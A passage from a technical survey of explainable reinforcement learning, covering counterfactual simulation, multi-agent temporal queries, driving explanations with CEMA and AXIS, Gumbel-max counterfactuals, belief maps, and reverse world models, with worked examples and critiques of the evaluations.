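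When a plan works but costs too much, the program looks for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost. For example, "attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500" shows that the user's plan is worse than one costing 20. The minimum comes from samples, so states the program never visited could have a lower cost. A concept can also avoid being ruled out by coincidence. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate a probability for each explanation, which also accounts for classifier errors.

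In tests on four failing plans in *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the method found the correct condition or cost in every case. The lowest probability it gave to a correct condition was 0.51. That condition holds in so many states that seeing it whenever the move worked was weak evidence for it, although the search had ruled out every other candidate after about 100 samples.

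All of these games were deterministic, so running a plan once was enough to show what it would do. On a slippery floor, the same move could fail by chance, and the program would have to tell such failures apart from those caused by a missing condition. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the system could switch to the user's plan if it is at least as good as the agent's.

### An order of events

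Few people could write out every move for a team of robots, so *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) lets the user specify only which tasks should happen, in what order, and which robots should do them. In the paper's running example, three robots have to put out a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. A user might ask why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone. Anything the user does not mention can happen at any time.

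Their program runs the trained team many times and records only which robot has completed which task. This produces a small map of the team's behaviour, with the frequency of each transition. The program then writes the question as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time:

$$P_{>0}\left[\Diamond(\tau_1\wedge\Diamond\tau_2)\right]$$

The diamond means "eventually". The formula holds if there is some chance that the team completes task $\tau_1$ and later $\tau_2$. A model checker, a program that exhaustively searches such a map, looks for a path that satisfies the formula. If it finds one, the answer is that the team can do what the user described.

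If the program finds no matching path, the map may just be incomplete, so it runs more rollouts. It starts them from states that already match as much of the question as possible and that it has sampled least. In the experiments it ran ten, each up to 50 steps long. If there is still no matching path, the program takes the earliest task that fails and compares the states in which the team did complete that task with all the others. A standard algorithm reduces the difference to a short logical condition.

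Suppose the user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then robot I to rescue the victim, and finally robots II and III to fight the fire. The program first explains that the robots have to fight the fire before removing the obstacle. It corrects the order, checks again and finds that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. It continues until the corrected plan works, so the user learns about every problem. Sreedharan and colleagues' method, by contrast, stops at the first failing step.

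Boggess and colleagues tried this on four benchmark environments, with teams of up to nine agents. Confirming a feasible order took 0.8 to 24.4 seconds, and explaining an infeasible one took up to 127 seconds.

A positive answer doesn't show how often the team follows the user's order, because one matching path is enough. A team that follows it once in 10,000 runs gets the same answer as a team that follows it half the time. A negative answer can be wrong if the behaviour is rare. If it occurs in one rollout out of 100, ten extra rollouts will miss it about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

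A deeper problem is that the word "must" in these explanations can be wrong, because the map contains only what the trained team does. If the robots could clear the obstacle first but had learned a habit of starting with the fire, every recorded run would begin with the fire, and the program would report that the fire must come first. The user would mistake a habit for a physical constraint. Sreedharan and colleagues' random walks are less prone to this error because they include actions that the policy would never choose.

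### Changing the other agents

In traffic, an agent often acts because of what somebody else is doing. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that explains a self-driving car's decisions by simulating many versions of the traffic around it. In the paper's main example, another car cuts in front and starts to slow down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. If a passenger asks why, the answer is that changing lanes reduces the time to the goal. If the passenger then asks why it is quicker, the answer is that the other car is slower and is braking.

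CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 possible continuations. The other vehicles can have different destinations and take different paths, while the self-driving car uses its normal planner. It changes lanes in some of these worlds and not in others. To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA compares the average rewards $r$ of the two groups, separately for travel time, collisions and other components:

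$$w=\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{lane change}]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{no lane change}]$$

CEMA takes the component with the largest difference as the purpose. To find what in the traffic caused the lane change, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts it from facts about the other vehicles, such as whether one stops or is slower than the self-driving car. CEMA then uses the facts with the most predictive weight as the explanation. For this calculation, it goes back further, to before the car's previous action, so that the events leading up to the lane change can vary too.

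CEMA's explanations agreed with those of experts on four driving scenarios. Gyevnar and colleagues then enlarged one scene to 20 vehicles. This gave 180 facts to choose from, most of them irrelevant, and CEMA still picked out the right causes. The results also held with far fewer simulations and much cruder predictions of how the other vehicles would behave.

Gyevnar and colleagues base the reward comparison on the way researchers measure a treatment's effect in a randomised trial. In a trial, though, chance decides who gets the treatment. A planner that reacts to the traffic would put different traffic in each group, and the comparison could then go badly wrong, as these invented figures show:

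| Traffic | Worlds with a lane change | Average journey | Worlds without one | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 45 | 14 seconds | 5 | 18 seconds |
| Light | 5 | 11 seconds | 45 | 10 seconds |
| All | 50 | 13.7 seconds | 50 | 10.8 seconds |

In heavy traffic, changing lanes saves four seconds. Across all 100 worlds, it appears to add almost three seconds to the trip, because the car mostly changes lanes when traffic is heavy. CEMA's answers in the tests were sensible, so this error probably didn't occur there. Simulating both choices in the same traffic would rule it out.

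### What would have happened

A question about the past also requires changing the agent's choice while keeping the traffic the same. Suppose a taxi driver can take a bridge or a tunnel. On an ordinary evening, the bridge takes 20 minutes and the tunnel 25. On one evening in ten, a football match fills the roads, and the bridge takes 40 minutes and the tunnel 30. On one match evening, the driver doesn't know about the match, takes the bridge and arrives after 40 minutes.

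Before the journey, the forecast averaged 25.5 minutes for the tunnel and 22 for the bridge, so the bridge was the sensible choice. Afterwards, the passenger asks what would have happened if they had taken the tunnel. The 40-minute journey shows that there was a match, so the answer is 30 minutes, a saving of 10. A program that simulated the tunnel again with fresh traffic would report 25.5 minutes and a saving of 14.5, because it would be comparing a real journey on match night with a simulated one on mostly quiet roads.

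The forecast shows whether the driver chose well given what the driver knew, and the retrospective answer shows how much of the delay was due to that choice. The driver chose well, but the choice still delayed the driver by ten minutes. Retrospective questions are also called hindsight counterfactuals, as in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024).

If the original journey took place in a simulator, a program can try to reproduce its chance events by reusing the same random numbers. This works only if each number still determines the same event. If the taxi's new route makes the simulator draw one number fewer at the start, the number that previously led to a match might now lead to a burst tyre. A real journey has no random numbers to reuse, so the program has to infer the chance events from what happened.

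A structural causal model makes this possible. It represents the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a chance variable $u$:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t)$$

All the randomness is in $u$, which the agent's action cannot affect. To answer a retrospective question, a program infers which values of $u$ fit the events that occurred, replaces the action, and runs the function again with those values. In the taxi example, $u$ is whether there was a match.

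Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that an ordinary transition model does not contain enough information for this, even if all its probabilities are correct. One of their examples has four possible outcomes. Recast as a choice of medical treatment, the probabilities are:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
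|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A patient received treatment A and had outcome 2, and a doctor asks what would have happened under treatment B. One way to model the chance involved is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and lay the outcomes end to end along that interval, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.50 under A, so the patient's number must be in that range. Under B, the same stretch belongs to outcome 3, but it would belong to outcome 4 if the order were 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders reproduce the table exactly, so no amount of data can show which is right.

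Outcome 3 is nevertheless an odd answer, because switching to B makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 just as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the original action and $p'_i$ its probability under the alternative. An observed outcome $i$ can change to $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

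The ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 can replace outcome 2. To produce answers that meet the condition, Oberst and Sontag give each outcome a random score $g_j$ from a Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest value of $\log p_j+g_j$ occurs. The program samples scores that fit the observed outcome, keeps them and switches to the other treatment's probabilities. In this example, the patient would still have had outcome 2 with about 77% probability, and would otherwise have had outcome 4. This rule cannot be tested with data either, but it matches most people's intuitions about cause and effect.

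Oberst and Sontag applied it to a simulator of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They recorded 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy and hid two variables from the records, blood glucose and whether the patient had diabetes. They then learned a transition model and a new policy from the remaining data. The new policy scored higher than the old one in the model's forecasts, although it was actually worse. The retrospective simulations overestimated it by just as much on average.

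The retrospective simulations had the advantage of being tied to particular patients. According to the model, about 10% of the recorded patients died but would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of them, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet all five retrospective simulations ended with the patient leaving hospital. A doctor could spot this mistake by reading the patient's chart, but a forecast for a new simulated patient can't be checked this way.

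Retrospective predictions may also be easier to learn than forecasts. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train agents with world models that predict how alternative actions would have turned out under the same chance events. They find these models easier to learn than ordinary ones when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. For instance, the evening's traffic is hard to predict, but once it is known, it may be fairly easy to work out how much longer the bridge took than the tunnel would have.

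Users can also ask about their own past choices. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), an operator gives a language-model agent an instruction for running a network and later asks what a different instruction would have led to. Answering requires working out what the agent would have done and simulating how the network would have responded.

CEMA's passengers also ask about the past, such as what would have happened if the other car hadn't cut in front. But CEMA resamples the other vehicles' behaviour in each simulated world, so its answers are closer to forecasts made from an earlier moment.

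### A language model that questions the simulator

So far, a person or a fixed procedure has decided what to simulate. In AXIS, a later system from the same group at Edinburgh, a language model decides. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give the model a written account of a traffic scene, including the vehicles' positions, speeds and manoeuvres, and a user's question about it. The model can then send four kinds of query to a driving simulator:

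| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| add | Puts a new vehicle into the scene, with a starting point and a destination |
| remove | Takes a vehicle out from the start of the simulation |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out chosen manoeuvres from a given time |
| what | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

In each round, the model sends one query, the simulator returns a new account of what happened and the car's rewards, and the model writes a provisional explanation. After the last round, the model writes a final explanation from everything it has gathered. Up to ten rounds are allowed, but most models stopped earlier, and the average was about five.

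In one scene, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. The language model DeepSeek-R1 explained that vehicle 0 was avoiding vehicle 1. It cited two simulations. The first prevented vehicle 1's manoeuvre, and vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. The second removed vehicle 1, which left vehicle 0 with nothing to avoid.

This tests a cause more directly than CEMA's correlations do, because the simulator changes one thing and computes what follows. However, each query produces only one run, which doesn't show how often the result would hold. Removing a vehicle from the start also changes what leads up to the moment in question. Without vehicle 1 ahead of it, for example, vehicle 0 might reach the junction sooner and meet different traffic.

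Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on 22 questions about ten driving scenarios. Five scenarios had normal driving, two had a vehicle that behaved irrationally, and three had a vehicle hidden from view. Five language models from 2024 and 2025 wrote explanations, both with AXIS and from the written account alone. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations.

The judge rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for preference, which combined how complete, detailed, trustworthy and satisfying it was. It rated correctness on the same scale by comparing the explanation with an expert's. It also used the explanation to predict the car's destination and next action, choosing from four options for each. The first four results columns below give the score without AXIS and then with it. The last gives the change in correctness when all of AXIS's rounds count, calculated from the paper's results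 for each scenario and weighted by the number of questions.

| Model | Preference | Correctness | Destination accuracy | Action accuracy | Correctness change, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 | 0.0 |
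| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 | −0.1 |

(The paper's table lists o4-mini, but its text names a different OpenAI model, o1.)

Correctness rose for all five models and destination accuracy for four, while action accuracy and preference each fell for three. DeepSeek-V3's action accuracy fell by 0.14, as much as GPT-4.1's rose, and with 22 questions, each change amounts to three answers. Gyevnár and colleagues nevertheless describe action prediction as improved or comparable for most models. Without any explanation, the judge predicted the next action correctly 53% of the time, slightly more often than with AXIS's explanations from DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1. Most of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

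### How much of the gain comes from AXIS?

The comparison favours AXIS because the main results use its best round, the one with the highest combined preference and correctness ratings from the judge, while the baseline had only one attempt. With enough attempts, even a method with no real advantage would look better. If ratings of 2, 3 and 4 were equally likely and independent, one attempt would average 3.0 and the best of five would average almost 3.9. That gain is larger than any correctness gain in the table.

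The paper does not make clear whether the researchers chose the best round for each question or one round for each model. Choosing one round for each model would matter much less. The last column of the table avoids the problem by averaging over every round. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 keep their full gains, Llama's disappears, o4-mini's falls by more than half, and DeepSeek-R1 does slightly worse than its baseline. This average is somewhat unfair to AXIS because it includes early explanations written after only one or two queries. The fairest measure would use only the final explanation, the one a user would receive.

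The two kinds of prediction are better evidence, because the judge's predictions were not used to choose the round. Destination predictions improved fairly consistently, but the results for action predictions were mixed.

Gyevnár and colleagues noticed that the judge often gave low preference scores to explanations that lacked raw data, such as exact times and distances, even though people might find such data unnecessary. This could explain some of the falls in preference. The expert explanation of the first scenario also mistakenly says the car moves left, when it moves to the right lane to prepare for a right turn. The researchers chose what information to give the models partly by measuring correctness on three of the ten test scenarios.

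It is also uncertain whether the counterfactual queries caused the improvement. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's low correctness to its failure to use "remove" and "whatif". Yet its correctness rose by 0.55 with AXIS, the second-largest gain of the five models, and the largest when every round is counted. Llama often got worse around the seventh round, when it queried a vehicle it had not yet tested and then based its explanation on that result alone.

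A useful control would be to let each model revise its explanation for the same number of rounds without a simulator, and to score only the final version. This would show how much of any improvement comes from the simulations rather than from extra attempts. Gyevnár and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with human judges.

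## Does a simulated future show what the agent itself expects?

The methods described so far show what a policy leads to in a simulator, which can differ from what the agent learned to expect. In the grid world, the agent goes up because going right led to capture in 12% of runs. Suppose the designers later slow the monster so that it catches the agent only 2% of the time. Going right is now worth about 63, compared with 48.8 for going up, but the trained agent still goes up. Rollouts in the new grid would correctly show the 2% risk, so the agent's choice would look like a mistake, and the user would not learn that the Q-values still reflect the old risk.

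Someone standing next to a robot only needs to know where it will go. A developer trying to fix the robot also needs to know what it learned to expect, because that shows which part of the training to change. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Information affects an outcome by changing what the agent does, but it can affect a prediction of the outcome without changing the agent's behaviour.

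### Acting without looking ahead

It isn't obvious that an agent expects anything. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest learned value, and a policy network maps a state to an action. Neither has to simulate what comes next, so "the agent expects to be caught" can only be shorthand for a forecast that its learned values contain or imply.

Even an agent that learned from simulated futures may not simulate any when it acts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow each action. A second network learns to choose actions and a third learns to estimate future reward, both from trajectories that the world model generates. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples each action from the second network without simulating what would follow.

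If the agent didn't use a consequence to choose its action, it is unclear how that consequence could be its reason for acting. The usual reply, as in the earlier monster example, is that training selected actions by their returns.

The reply applies only to consequences that affected the reward in training, or in the simulated experience used for training, because no others could have shaped the policy. If the route up happens to pass a pond that has no effect on the reward, every rollout will include the pond, but the pond doesn't explain why the agent chose the route. In a state unlike any the agent met in training, its action is a by-product of what it learned in other states, and any good consequences may be luck.

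An experiment in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, shows what a learned forecast can add to a rollout. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent that earned a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health changed. The agent ended 69% of 10,000 recorded games by walking into lava. Someone watching rollouts might conclude that it had never learned to avoid lava.

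The agent's value function, the network that estimated its future reward, suggests another explanation. Just before the agent entered the lava, this estimate was negative in 72% of cases, and in 99% the agent was low on food, water or energy. Starving would have reduced its health and therefore its reward, while lava ended the game without a penalty. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava. The agent did not use the value function to choose actions during the recorded games, but the function had helped train the policy that chose them.

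They also edited one detail of a state at a time to see how the estimate changed. In about 96% of the states tested, the estimate was highest when there was a diamond nearby and the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. The value function had therefore learned something about what the agent could do next. But its output is a single number, so the researchers had to edit states and change the rewards to work out which future events it reflected.

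### Two routes with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield, in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), ask whether anyone can work backwards from Q-values to the future states behind them. Their example is a small maze with no randomness and no discounting. From the start, going up leads to an upper junction and going down leads to a lower one, with no reward for either move. The agent then moves once more and collects a reward:

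| | Reward for going up | Reward for going down |
|---|---|---|
| Upper junction | 2 | 1 |
| Lower junction | 1 | 2 |

In the starting state, both moves have a Q-value of 2 because the agent can collect 2 at either junction. The value of that state therefore doesn't show which route the agent expects to take.

The rest of the Q-table does not show what follows from going up. Suppose someone rewired the maze so that going up led to the lower junction and going down led to the upper one. Every Q-value would stay the same, so a person who had only the Q-table could not tell the two mazes apart.

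Yau and colleagues state as a theorem that when an environment has several optimal policies, nobody can recover such an explanation after training. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the proof consists of one counterexample. It shows only that recovery from Q-values is not always possible.

In fact, recovery is often possible. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that in environments with a finite number of states and no randomness, the Q-values, policy and rewards together determine where every action leads, for almost every reward function. A reward function drawn at random has probability zero of being an exception. The maze is an exception because of its exact tie. If the best reward at the lower junction were 2.1, going down would be worth 2.1 and going up 2, so anyone who knew that the two moves led to the two junctions could tell which led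 where.

But designers don't draw rewards at random. They tend to choose round numbers, and a maze with a single reward at the goal has many ties, because all squares at the same distance from the goal have the same value. Randomness in the environment makes recovery even harder, because for each action one must work out a probability for every possible next state, and a single reward function supplies only one equation. Letcher and colleagues show that in some environments even the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor are not enough if they all use the same reward function. An agent trained on as many different goals as there are states generally provides enough equations.

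With a transition model of the maze, one can still simulate the agent going up and see that it arrives at the upper junction, where its policy then takes it up again to collect 2. The agent's tie-breaking rule settles the tie at the start. The theorem therefore doesn't affect van der Waa and colleagues' method as a way of forecasting behaviour. But a rollout cannot recover the experience that produced the Q-values if that experience differed from the simulation.

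### Recording expectations during training

Yau and colleagues solve this by recording the expected future while the agent learns. Alongside the Q-table, the program keeps a second table, $H$, which they call a belief map. For each action in each state, $H$ lists every state and action that might come later, with a discounted count of visits to each. Khan and colleagues calculated the same kind of counts from a known model, but these come from the agent's own training.

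Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, where the action with the highest Q-value is $a^*$. The program then updates both tables:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\right]$$

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a^*)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The map $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ has a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The two rules are identical except that $Q$ adds a reward where $H$ adds a visit.

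In the small maze, let $\alpha$ be 0.5, let both tables start at zero, and have the agent go up twice in every run, collecting 2 each time. The entries for going up from the start then develop as follows:

| Runs completed | Q-value | Expected visits to "up at the upper junction" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Many | 2 | 1 |

In every row, the Q-value is the number of visits times the reward of 2. Yau and colleagues prove that this always holds for tables that start at zero. Multiplying every entry in a belief map by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

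$$\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a} H(s,a)[\tilde s,\tilde a]\;R(\tilde s,\tilde a)=Q(s,a)$$

The proof is by induction. Both sides start at zero. If the equation holds before an update, multiplying the update rule for $H$ by the rewards turns the old $H$ into the old $Q$, the visit to the current state into $r$, and $H(s',a^*)$ into $Q(s',a^*)$. This gives the update rule for $Q$, so the equation still holds after the update.

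This requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. In blackjack, it also depends on the dealer's cards, so Yau and colleagues added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. In their *Supplementary Materials for 'What Did You Think Would Happen?'* (2020), they also recalculated the Q-values for a pole-balancing task from its belief maps. The results matched the originals except for tiny rounding errors.

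However, a map can be wrong even when its total matches. For example, a map for going up from the start of the maze would also add up to 2 if it had one visit to "down at the lower junction", although going up never leads there. The reason to trust $H$ is that it went through the same updates as $Q$, using the same experiences.

The word "belief" also needs some caution. The agent never uses $H$ to choose actions, so deleting it would not change the agent's behavior. A belief map describes the experience behind a Q-value. In the second and third rows of the maze table, for example, the map recorded only a quarter of a visit to the upper junction, then half, although the agent always went there. Early in training, $H$ underestimates visits because it starts from zero, just as $Q$ underestimates rewards.

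To contrast two actions, Yau and colleagues subtract one belief map from the other. They tried this with a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. At one point, the best action had a Q-value of 7.71 and the second-best 7.08, and the maps showed that the two led to different routes. At another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. This contrast requires no foil policy but, like COViz, covers only one different action.

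### Where expectation and behaviour differ

In blackjack, a player can hit (take another card) or stick (take no more). A player who goes over 21 goes bust and loses the hand. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands. Both held cards worth 7 while the dealer showed a 5. For hitting, the poorly trained agent's belief map gave more weight to eventually going bust than the well-trained agent's did. The poorly trained agent also tended to stick too early.

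A rollout could miss what the agent expects. Suppose a blackjack agent learns from recorded hands that include ten hits on 12, six of which went bust. The true risk is 31%, since only a ten or a picture card makes the player go bust, but the agent learns a risk of 60%. It therefore sticks on 12, even against a dealer's 7, where hitting is the better play. A rollout of its policy contains no busts, because the agent doesn't hit. Simulating a hit would show the true risk, which doesn't explain why the agent sticks. The belief map would contain the 60% estimate, and the developer would know to collect more hands.

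The mismatch in cartpole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, has a different cause. The exact position and speed of the cart and pole determine everything that follows, so every simulation from the same point gives the same result. But Yau and colleagues grouped these measurements into 162 coarse states for the agent. Starting points that looked identical to the agent could lead to quite different futures, so its belief map was spread over many more states than the rollout.

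Neither picture is wrong here, because the rollout predicts one run, while the belief map averages over runs that the agent can't distinguish. A simulator could probably reproduce some of the spread across those runs by starting many rollouts from slightly different positions within the same coarse state. This would show how uncertain the agent's information was without a belief map.

The reviewers questioned how much belief maps add to simulation. One called simulating the agent's behaviour "a pretty easy thing to do" and saw little use for belief maps unless the agent's expectations differed from reality. When Yau and colleagues gave an example of such a mismatch, the reviewer replied that it showed only that people could engineer one. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) also calls the mismatch a major assumption and asks for experiments showing that it occurs in the real world.

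The blackjack example doesn't meet that request, because the researchers chose to restrict the agent's training data. Still, the causes of mismatch that Yau and colleagues list are ordinary. Conditions can change after training, especially when other agents change their behaviour. Q-learning tends to overestimate values. Many agents also learn repeatedly from stored experiences, which may not be typical of what they will meet. These causes plausibly produce mismatches often, but the paper does not measure how frequent or how large the mismatches are.

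Developers must also decide to use belief maps before training an agent, whereas a rollout works on any finished agent for which a transition model exists. The maps are also large. The taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, so its Q-table needs 3,000 numbers, but a full set of belief maps needs 9 million.

Neural networks can replace the tables, but then the proof no longer applies, because it requires both tables to start at zero and neural networks start with random values. A table that starts with random values still approaches the right answer eventually. Yau and colleagues trained a separate network to produce belief maps for cartpole and the taxi. The taxi's contrastive maps were fuzzier than those from tables, though they showed similar intentions. Yau and colleagues warn that an incorrect map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and even to hold the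 wrong party accountable after an accident. Towers, Du and colleagues, who forecast rewards by time step instead in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), object that nobody had shown belief maps to work in complex environments.

### Working out expectations after training

Letcher and colleagues' result suggests a way to find out what a trained agent expects. Their method, P-learning, keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts an initial guess at the transition model until each Q-value equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that the model predicts. They describe the resulting model as one possible "subjective belief" of the agent. Running the policy in this model would simulate the future that the agent's Q-values imply.

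One test of P-learning used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints, and an agent trained on four goals. The agent's Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. Across networks of different sizes, the models extracted from better-performing agents were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

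This partly supports the reviewers' doubts. If a competent agent's values imply nearly correct transitions, a rollout in the implied model will look much like one in a good simulator, and the two will differ mainly for weak agents, like the one in blackjack. But the Reacher result also shows that an agent can misjudge how good its actions are even when its implied model is almost right. A rollout in that model would not show why the Q-values were wrong.

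Another of their tests raises doubt about whether the extracted model is the agent's own. They trained two agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill, one with goals about position and the other with goals about speed. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Both agents may have learned the same mistake, or the extraction method may have introduced it. Testing the method on an agent trained with a known false transition would help show which explanation is right.

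An agent's actions alone can be enough if the agent is sufficiently capable. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals. The agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. By offering such an agent choices between different goals and observing what it does, an algorithm can estimate the probability $P$ of any transition with an error of at most

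$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that handles 51 sub-goals with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 11 percentage points for a transition with a probability of 50%. For a 1% transition, it is at most about 2 points, which is twice the probability itself. A highly competent agent might therefore have learned nothing about a rare accident. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities in this way from agents that care only about the next step.

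### A plan inside the network

One of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested testing belief maps by using them to change what the agent does. Yau and colleagues' maps could not pass this test because the agent doesn't use them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on plans they found inside an agent's network.

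Bush and colleagues studied an agent with no built-in world model that played Sokoban on an 8×8 grid, where it had to push four boxes onto targets. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These classifiers did much better than similar ones given only the board. Their outputs, drawn as arrows on the grid, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving.

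The researchers then built levels with a short path, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short path as squares the agent would never enter and the start of the long path as the agent's next direction. When they made this change in the last layer, the agent took the long path in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when they used random patterns. A similar change to the planned route of a box succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

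This agent uses a forecast when it acts, even though nobody designed it to. So the objection that policies don't look ahead is wrong for some agents. Its decoded plan can also show what a rollout omits, such as a route the agent considered and then abandoned. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether ordinary agents generally learn to plan.

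### Running a world model backwards

It is easier to look for an agent's expectations when the agent has a world model, as DreamerV3 does. DreamerV3's policy learned from futures that this model generated, so a rollout in the model resembles the policy's training data more closely than a rollout in an outside simulator does. The resemblance is imperfect because the model kept changing during training, and earlier versions of it generated the early training data.

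*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanations on DreamerV3. A user names the action the agent should have taken, and the world model predicts the state that would have followed.

For questions about the past, such a prediction has the weakness that Oberst and Sontag found in ordinary transition models. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that world models trained on what actually happened have the same weakness, and offers an approximate remedy. Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres at full power and 6 metres at half power. At full power, the boat actually travels 7 metres because of an unseen current. The model alone would still predict that the boat would have travelled 6 metres at half power. The remedy adds the difference between the model's two predictions to the actual distance,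 giving 7 + (6 − 10) = 3 metres. In four simulators, this raised the share of variation the answers explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The remedy can fail when the disturbance changes the strength of the action, for example if weeds around the propeller halve its thrust.

Singh and colleagues think users can often guess what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action. They want to show instead how the world would have had to differ for the agent to choose that action. In their example, a user who learns that a robot responds to a pallet's colour can swap the pallet without retraining the robot.

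To generate that earlier state, they train a reverse world model. The ordinary model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. For the reverse model, the program takes the same recorded sequences, removes the rewards and puts the steps in the opposite order. It then pairs each state with the action that led to it, so that the model learns to predict the state before. An explanation takes three steps:

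1. The user names a different action for the current state.
2. The forward model predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. The reverse model takes that predicted state and the action, and generates an image of a state that could have come before.

The agents in the paper gather ingredients for coffee in a modified version of Crafter, where milk comes from a cow. If someone removes the cow, an agent may wander off course. The generated image could then show the cow in its usual place, and the user would see what was missing.

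Singh and colleagues describe the generated state as one in which the policy would have picked the user's action, but they did not train the reverse model to find such a state. It learns which states tended to come before a given action and result in the recorded data. The probability it assigns to an earlier state $s$ should be roughly proportional to three things multiplied together:

$$P(s\mid s',a)\;\propto\;d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

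Here $d(s)$ is how often the agent was in state $s$ during training, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often it took action $a$ there, and the last factor is the chance that the action led to $s'$. The agent's preferences appear in the middle factor, but how often it visited a state can outweigh them. Suppose the agent visited state A 1,000 times and went right in 5% of those visits, mostly while exploring. It visited state B 20 times and went right every time. If going right from either state always leads to $s'$, A accounts for 50 of the 70 recorded cases. The reverse model should therefore generate A 71% of the time, even though the agent almost never chooses to go right there.

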